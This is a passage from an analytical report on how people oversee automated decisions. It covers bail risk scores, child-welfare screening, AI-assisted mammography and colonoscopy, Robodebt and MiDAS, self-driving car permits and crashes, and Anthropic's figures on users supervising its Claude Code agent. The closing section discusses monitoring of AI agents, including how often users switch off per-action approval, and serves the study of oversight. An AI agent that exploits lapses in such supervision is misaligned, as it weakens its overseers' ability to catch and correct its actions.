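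The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges paid too much attention to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

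These results assume that judges had one legitimate aim, to prevent misconduct before trial. The law in that city sets this as their only aim, and the findings held up under several definitions of misconduct. But Virginia's judges readily pursued other aims, so some of what looks like poor prediction here could be judges doing the same.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced less favourable results for the algorithm. From 2017 to 2019, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of the hearings and counted two kinds of error: releasing without cash bail someone who then offends, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have offended.

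Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomisation makes a comparison possible. Let *a* be the share of all defendants who are released and offend, *b* the share who are released and don't, and *s* the share who would not offend if released. The error rate is

*a* + (*s* − *b*).

The value of *s* is unknown. But random assignment makes it about the same with and without the score, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it.

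Seeing the score did not significantly change the judges' error rate. Following it automatically would have produced more errors than the judges made, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved without it. The final results also showed little difference. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it.

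Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score predicted poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect overseer could have done little, because either decision usually led to the same result.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a second trial of the same instrument, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. There the judges were far stricter than the advice. The published figures for judges who saw a recommendation work out as follows:

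| Court | Rejected advice to release | Rejected advice to detain or set bail |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Dane County | 11% | 48% |
| Utah counties | 72% | 16% |

The override rates in the first two rows are almost identical, so they don't reveal that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, while those in Dane County did better than theirs. Part of this difference comes from how performance was measured. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the Dane County study also penalized the algorithm for being stricter than the judges.

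*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and finds no evidence that judges rely on them too much. The first finding is well supported, but the second relies on how often judges reject recommendations, which doesn't show whether they reject the wrong ones. A judge who rejected a third of all recommendations at random would still follow two-thirds of the wrong ones.

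Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures, Dane County judges agreed with the score 70% of the time when they had not seen it and about 76% of the time when they had, so most of the judges who followed the score would have made the same decision without it. The review instead gives 70% as the rate for judges who saw the score.

### A fault in Allegheny County

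Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, that predicts whether a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. When the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen labeled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

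The county later discovered that some records had reached the model as zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the score on the screen, the two rates would have been the same. The results of the investigations supported the workers' decisions. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

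The evidence that workers caught errors is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. Below the top of the scale, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar imbalance among Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing arithmetical mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences, so the errors people catch may depend on which errors they fear.

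This is much better evidence than an override rate. It compares cases that looked the same on the screen but deserved different scores, so it can show whether workers rejected the mistaken advice in particular. A worker who overrode the tool at random or out of general dislike would override both groups about equally often. The workers were handling real reports and didn't know that anyone would later check their decisions against a corrected score.

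The study was not a randomised experiment, and the fault affected some kinds of family record more than others. Most of the errors were small. The corrected score is a better prediction, but it can still be wrong about a child. The study also does not show that workers noticed anything odd about the scores. They may have barely looked at them and decided from the call and the family's file, where the missing information was still visible.

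That last possibility is useful to anyone designing a review process. The workers could open the original records and had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, but leave open whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system scored each mammogram first. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. The AI procedure reduced reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If that figure counts readings, about one mammogram in eight in the AI group still got a second reader.

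The researchers checked for harm during the study. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The main test took longer because it depended on interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

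The trial had a written exit criterion that the interval cancer rate with AI must not be more than 20% higher than the standard rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI procedure passed narrowly, since the upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. The first figure slightly overstates the AI's benefit. Together with the interval cancer counts, it implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a gain of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the other 65 were probably tumours that would have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, which screening is meant to find early.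 Others might never have caused harm, and the AI group may by chance have had more cancers to begin with.

MASAI tested the division of labour between radiologists and AI as a whole, so it can't show how often radiologists caught a cancer that the AI had scored as low-risk. A hospital would want to know this before letting the AI clear mammograms by itself. Waiting for full evidence before moving to the next stage can also take years. The last women joined the trial in December 2022 and the main result appeared in January 2026, by which time many Swedish regions had already started using AI.

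Hospitals can test an AI system before it affects anyone's care by running it in shadow mode on new cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates a Google system that found 54% of the cancers in a set of 115,973 old British mammograms, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran the system in shadow mode on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. The new data differed enough from the old that the system's threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting, which testing on old images alone would not have revealed.

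### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to doctors' own skill after AI is introduced, which shadow trials and MASAI do not measure. Four Polish centres introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021, and from then on the appointment date determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

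Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Bainbridge had warned of this kind of decline, and it occurred among experienced doctors. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study's design leaves room for other explanations of the fall. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Three months is also very little time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

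The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%. If AI helps detection and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is also consistent with a change in workload or patients that affected examinations both with and without AI.

A lapse of attention seems at least as likely as lost skill, since doctors used to a machine drawing boxes round polyps may search less actively without it. To find out, researchers would have to assign some doctors to months with AI and others to months without, then test them all unaided. Until then, a hospital that relies on unaided colonoscopy as a backup for its AI should check periodically that its doctors still find as many adenomas without it.

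### Why professionals at work behave differently

Students in a flight simulator followed 65% of wrong instructions, while judges in two of the courts rejected about half of all advice to detain or set bail. The difference in tasks explains some of this gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias mostly uses diagnostic tasks, which have an answer the person could in principle find. A risk score predicts what someone will do months from now. Judges know that such predictions often fail, and they have no instrument reading to check one against.

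Professionals also tend to know things that the system doesn't, whereas experimenters usually give participants the same facts as the machine, or fewer, to make the comparison fair. A bail judge, for example, may read that the defendant is homeless or has threatened a witness. This extra information gives professionals more good reasons to disagree with the system, but the mid-Atlantic judges' decisions suggest that it also gives them more bad ones.

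Blame can also influence whether judges follow a recommendation, because they have much more to fear from releasing someone who then commits a violent crime than from jailing someone who would have done nothing. In New York City, a release assessment recommended letting 79% of people charged with violent felonies go without bail from 2021 to 2023, but judges did so for only 25%, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025). The gap was much smaller for misdemeanours, where the assessment recommended release without bail for 92% of people and judges granted it to 78%.

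A recommendation can change a decision without changing anyone's view of the risk. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if the decision turned out badly. Virginia's risk scores for sex offenders were supposed to permit only longer sentences, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest the same explanation.

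By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain, then went back to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so accountability made these judges more deferential without making them more accurate. Laboratory experiments miss this kind of deference because their participants don't face re-election.

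The effect of experience is harder to judge, because people can learn a system's weak points over time or stop looking for them. Virginia's judges used their scores less over time, which doesn't look like growing complacency, but these judges had learned to sentence without scores.

Finally, researchers can check every decision against a known correct answer in a laboratory, but rarely in the field. Cancer screening comes close, because most dangerous cancers are eventually detected, though counting them took years in the MASAI trial. In Allegheny County, the closest available check was whether another official decided to offer the family help. Professionals' apparent independence from automated advice may be partly good judgement and partly noise, and in most field studies researchers cannot tell how much is each.

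### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency continues to make decisions without checking them properly. The welfare agency had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with tax records. When the two didn't match, staff investigated, for example by asking an employer for payslips. From 2016 a computer system did most of this work, and the number of cases it opened rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

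The tax records gave annual income, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If recipients didn't supply fortnightly details, the system divided the year's earnings evenly across all fortnights. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The system would treat that $1,000 as undeclared earnings and demand that the person repay benefits.

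Australia's Department of Human Services started its automated debt scheme, Robodebt, with a small release in July 2016 but expanded it within months. In 2017, in response to a question from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department said it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. It could easily have tested the scheme in shadow mode by calculating a few hundred debts from averaged annual income and comparing them with the same debts calculated from payslips. In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

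A trial might not have stopped the scheme, though, because an exit criterion only works if the people in charge are prepared to stop. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies in claims, sent out questionnaires, and could find a person guilty of fraud if no satisfactory reply came back. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum.

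Robert Charette reported the results of the agency's later review of its decisions in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in IEEE Spectrum. Of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer made alone over almost two years, 85% were wrong. At that rate, a random check of 20 findings would have turned up 17 mistakes on average.

Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 fraud findings, and 44% of those were wrong too. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap in error rates doesn't measure what the staff contributed. But even with staff involved, the error rate was disastrous for a process that accuses people of fraud.

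### Whether the law should count on overseers

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them and, worse, that the requirement makes faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can defend a system it should never have bought by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, then blame that official when things go wrong.

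Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suited to one at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the agency's justification. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which does not require testing whether oversight works.

One reply is that a person can serve purposes other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity, and keeping a process going when the software fails. They share much of Green's unease, but want lawmakers to specify the human's role and provide what is needed to perform it. A Robodebt official with time to hear an explanation and the power to cancel a debt would have been worth having even if they were no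 better at arithmetic than the computer.

The field evidence also counts against the strongest version of Green's first claim, since call workers in Allegheny County treated many wrong scores differently from right ones, and a minority of bail judges improved on their algorithm. It does not undermine his second claim. Neither the county nor the court knew how well its overseers were doing until researchers worked it out years later, and in Allegheny County the researchers could do so only because of an accident. Both the best and the worst of those judges would have met the requirements of a law that only requires an overseer.

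Green's remedy is difficult in practice because an agency can't fully measure oversight of a tool that nobody is using yet. The agency can test the tool in shadow mode and test its staff by planting errors in old cases, but neither test reproduces the pressure of an election or of a supervisor who dislikes delays. The agency would still need a limited trial on real cases, with an end date and a way to compensate anyone the trial harms.

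## Automated vehicles: permits, crash records and inquiries

Companies have run limited trials of self-driving cars on public roads for more than a decade. California has one of the most complete public records of these trials, because it requires companies to apply for a new permit at each stage and report on what their cars do.

### California's three permits

In California, a company with a testing permit may drive its cars on public roads if a trained employee sits at the wheel, ready to take over. A driverless testing permit lets the cars travel without that employee, and a deployment permit opens the service to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed testing with a driver since 2014 and driverless cars since April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*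 (2026), a background paper for a hearing. By June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, six had received permits for driverless testing, and three had received permits to deploy without a driver. Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's rules for passenger services.

| Permit | Main requirements | Test miles needed first, for cars |
|---|---|---|
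| Testing with a driver | Trained drivers with three years' experience and no drink-driving offence for ten years | None |
| Driverless testing | A link to a remote operator; a plan for dealing with police and firefighters; a stated set of roads and conditions | 50,000 with a driver |
| Deployment | Certification that the car can obey the rules of the road | 50,000 without a driver |

The DMV added the mileage requirements in April 2026. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each stage, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would only rule out rates above about 60 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have fewer than four. The mileage requirement can keep out companies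 that have barely tested their cars, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The new rules therefore also require a safety case, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains.

Under California's old reporting rules, companies had to send the DMV crash reports for cars they were testing, but not for cars they had deployed. The state was therefore entitled to less information just as more people began to ride in the cars. In practice it still received crash data, and federal rules required crash reports from every company. Since April 2026, California has required crash reports under every permit, even if the federal requirement ends.

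### Why disengagements were a poor exit criterion

A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology has failed or safety requires a person to take over. Companies testing in California had to report each year how often this happened, why, and over how many miles. Journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. For 2022, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement in tests with a driver, and Waymo about 17,000. Cruise lost its driverless permits the next year, even though its figure was more than five times Waymo's.

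The ratio depends heavily on the company's choices. The company can improve it by testing on quiet roads, telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, or deciding that a particular takeover wasn't necessary for safety. When a careful test driver takes over early, the ratio gets worse even though the test is safer.

A disengagement can also cause a crash when nobody is at the wheel to take over. In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down. Tiny rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to indicate, wrongly, that the car had lost track of its position. If an alert employee had been at the wheel, the shutdown might only have been recorded as a disengagement in an annual report.

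The DMV abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report their total mileage, system failures, and each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. During testing they must also report hard braking on faster roads. The DMV defines hard braking by how sharply the car slows and for how long. Companies have less room for judgement about these events than about disengagements, but the braking reports won't include cases where a car should have braked and didn't.

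### The Tempe crash

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one while a person sat at the wheel. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, which had no comparable permit system.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings.

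The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its own system would have avoided 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

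The driver had a television programme streaming on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one the previous autumn. A camera inside the car recorded the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency, which is a predictable result of watching a machine that usually works. It criticised Arizona's oversight too.

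Uber had made the driver the last safeguard and then removed almost everything that might have compensated for a lapse in attention. It could have checked how well this safeguard worked by reviewing a sample of its own footage. When the company resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention and left Volvo's automatic braking on, none of which required new technology.

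Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. That outcome closely fits Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, though the driver was in fact negligent.

### Cruise's last weeks

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial service in San Francisco 24 hours a day. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no milder penalty, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

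On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then drove another 20 feet with her trapped underneath. The software had misclassified the impact as a collision on the car's side, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a crash like that. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, but a human driver would probably have got out to look here.

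Cruise showed officials a video of the crash the next day. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had meant to show the whole video but had connection problems. Even by the firm's account, nobody at the meeting mentioned the dragging, although many people at Cruise knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator.

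The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise never got them back. In November the company recalled 950 cars to correct the software. It later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand. Cruise could repair the pull-over rule in weeks, but a regulator that relies on a company's account of its failures has little evidence to use once it doubts that account.

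### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost all of them in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The company publishes a comparison with human drivers on its safety website. Waymo reports how many fewer crashes its cars had, from which the totals follow:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at human rates | Difference |
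|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Waymo's rate and the human rate. Three crashes are compatible with a true rate of up to about nine over this distance, which would still be 84% below the human rate.

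The Waymo counts come from crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo's researchers do the analysis, using the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which was published in a peer-reviewed journal. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, so Waymo's authorship is less of a concern.

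Waymo weights the human crash rates towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which partly addresses the criticism that robotaxis might drive on easier roads. It has no suitable data to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi might care more about how Waymo compares with sober professional drivers, but no public data allow that comparison. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models.

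Unreported crashes affect the figures more. Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, with no occupants who could be injured. In California, Waymo carried passengers for only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles it drove between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly. However, the fall in airbag crashes is as large as the fall in injury crashes, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

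The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected at human crash rates. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so these figures can't show how often a robotaxi's sudden braking contributed. California's new reports on hard braking may help answer that, though they cover only cars in testing.

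None of this shows how often Waymo's cars kill people. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. Waymo cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but their reliability depends on the simulation's accuracy.

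Waymo's figures also pool many versions of its software. The company uses an internal safety review to decide whether to release each version, then uses the crash record to check that the review works. The public can therefore inspect the results of past releases, but not the evidence Waymo uses to approve the next one.

### School buses

Traffic laws in Texas and Georgia require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation because of a single news report, reasoning in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done this before.

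Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to a software update released on 20 August, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Neither the feature nor the update caused the fault alone, but together they sometimes led cars that had stopped correctly for a school bus to calculate that they were blocking it and drive on.

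Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. A 50,000-mile test would have had about a 4% chance of producing a citation. Citations undercount violations, but a small trial could still easily have missed the problem. No crash resulted, so Waymo's crash rates didn't reveal it either.

Waymo updated its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car's system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, adds that five human drivers passed the same bus.

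In this case the software had stopped the car, and the human assistant, who was meant to be a safeguard, set it moving again. Consulting a person was reasonable, but an answer that wrongly let the car proceed was far more dangerous than one that wrongly kept it stopped. Waymo could have made the car wait until the stop arms folded, regardless of the assistant's answer. It could also use seeded errors to measure how often its assistants make this mistake.

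In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Both claims could be true, and the agency has not yet determined how many of the later incidents came from the software, the assistants or something else.

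### Freeways, floods and a power cut

Waymo introduced freeway driving in stages, carrying its own employees for nearly two years before offering rides to the public in November 2025. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company's cars had driven into closed construction zones 13 times, and that it issued its sixth recall. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May to work on the problem.

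In November three more Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and fixes, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said nobody was hurt in these incidents, and it also paused freeway rides in other states. At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

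Waymo had learned little from more than 200 million miles on city streets about how its cars would respond to a row of cones across a freeway ramp at night. Airliners on longer ETOPS routes flew with the same engines in much the same air, whereas a robotaxi on a freeway uses the same software but meets different signs, higher speeds and workers on foot.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, and too many requests arrived at once. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and waited on hold for 53 minutes on one call. A remote team large enough for scattered problems may be far too small when one event affects the whole fleet, a weakness that a few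 cars could not have shown.

Restricting where the cars go is often the quickest safeguard. Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April 2026, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which NHTSA (2026) lists as an interim fix, while engineers still worked on a permanent remedy. This method works only for hazards the company can anticipate, so it is easier to use for flooded roads than for unplanned police roadblocks.

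### Tesla with and without monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front seat of each (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA 'Investigates' Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic*, 2025). It began removing observers from some cars in January 2026. In September it started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel (Stanciuc, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*, 2026). The sequence resembles California's staged permits, but Tesla set its own conditions for each step and has published no exit criteria that outsiders could check.

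Tesla's Cybercabs had eight crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already* (Loynds, 2026). Judging whether they are more dangerous than human drivers or Tesla's earlier robotaxis would also require the distance driven and the severity of each crash.

To compare cars with and without observers fairly, outsiders would also need to know how often the observers intervened. Throughout 2025 Tesla marked even the descriptions in its crash reports to NHTSA as confidential.

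People remain part of the system after the observer leaves the car. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, one of Tesla's crash reports from 2026 is categorized as a remote operator collision. A remote operator sees the road through cameras and a data connection, so remote oversight is a different safeguard with its own errors. Tesla can't assume that a remote operator will catch what an observer in the car would have caught.

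### What companies and regulators learned

Companies learned how to supervise test drivers by testing with a driver in the car, though Uber learned this only after a death. They learned much less about what a driverless car should do after a crash, because the driver would normally take over at that point. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while responding to a crash. A company preparing for driverless operation could test this response separately by staging collisions with dummies on a closed track and forbidding the driver to help.

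Regulators also learned in stages. After the trouble with Cruise in 2023, California passed a law in 2024 that requires an emergency telephone line and gives emergency officials ways to get a stuck car moved. Since July 2026, remote staff have had to answer that line within 30 seconds. The San Francisco power cut happened after the law passed but before this requirement took effect. The DMV's rules of April 2026 also let the agency reduce a company's fleet, hours or permitted roads without revoking its permit. The freeway ban is one such restriction, and it allowed Waymo to keep operating on city streets.

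Milder penalties may also encourage honesty. If a regulator can respond to a bad report only by shutting the company down, the company has a strong reason to leave things out. Cruise was in a position close to that. It still needed to expect a worse penalty for concealing the dragging than for the dragging itself, and it eventually received a worse penalty for the concealment.

Even honest crash reports can't reveal problems that haven't yet caused a crash. NHTSA learned about the school bus violations from the news, and the DMV knew about stuck robotaxis only from social media and the press. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing their stop arms. Because the company under investigation doesn't control those cameras, their footage is especially useful for checking its account.

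California now lets police issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves it in the car, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV still depends on the company to report its own car's violation. The rules specify no penalty for the violation.

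## Records of how people supervise AI agents

The developer of a software agent can log every action the agent takes and every click its user makes, including during the uneventful use that robotaxi crash reports leave out. Anthropic has published the most extensive figures of this kind, mostly about its programming agent, Claude Code. Like robotaxi companies, Anthropic collects the data on its own product and chooses what to release.

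### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code by default required users to approve each action. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned this requirement off in about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Interruptions also became more common with experience. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The rate nearly doubled, but the increase was only about four turns in every hundred. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took these figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene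 much more often.

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. New users check each step in advance, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a law requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

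The same figures could also mean that experienced users pay less attention and notice problems later, when the agent has gone further astray. The figures count late and prompt interruptions the same way. Anthropic accepts that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The approval figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

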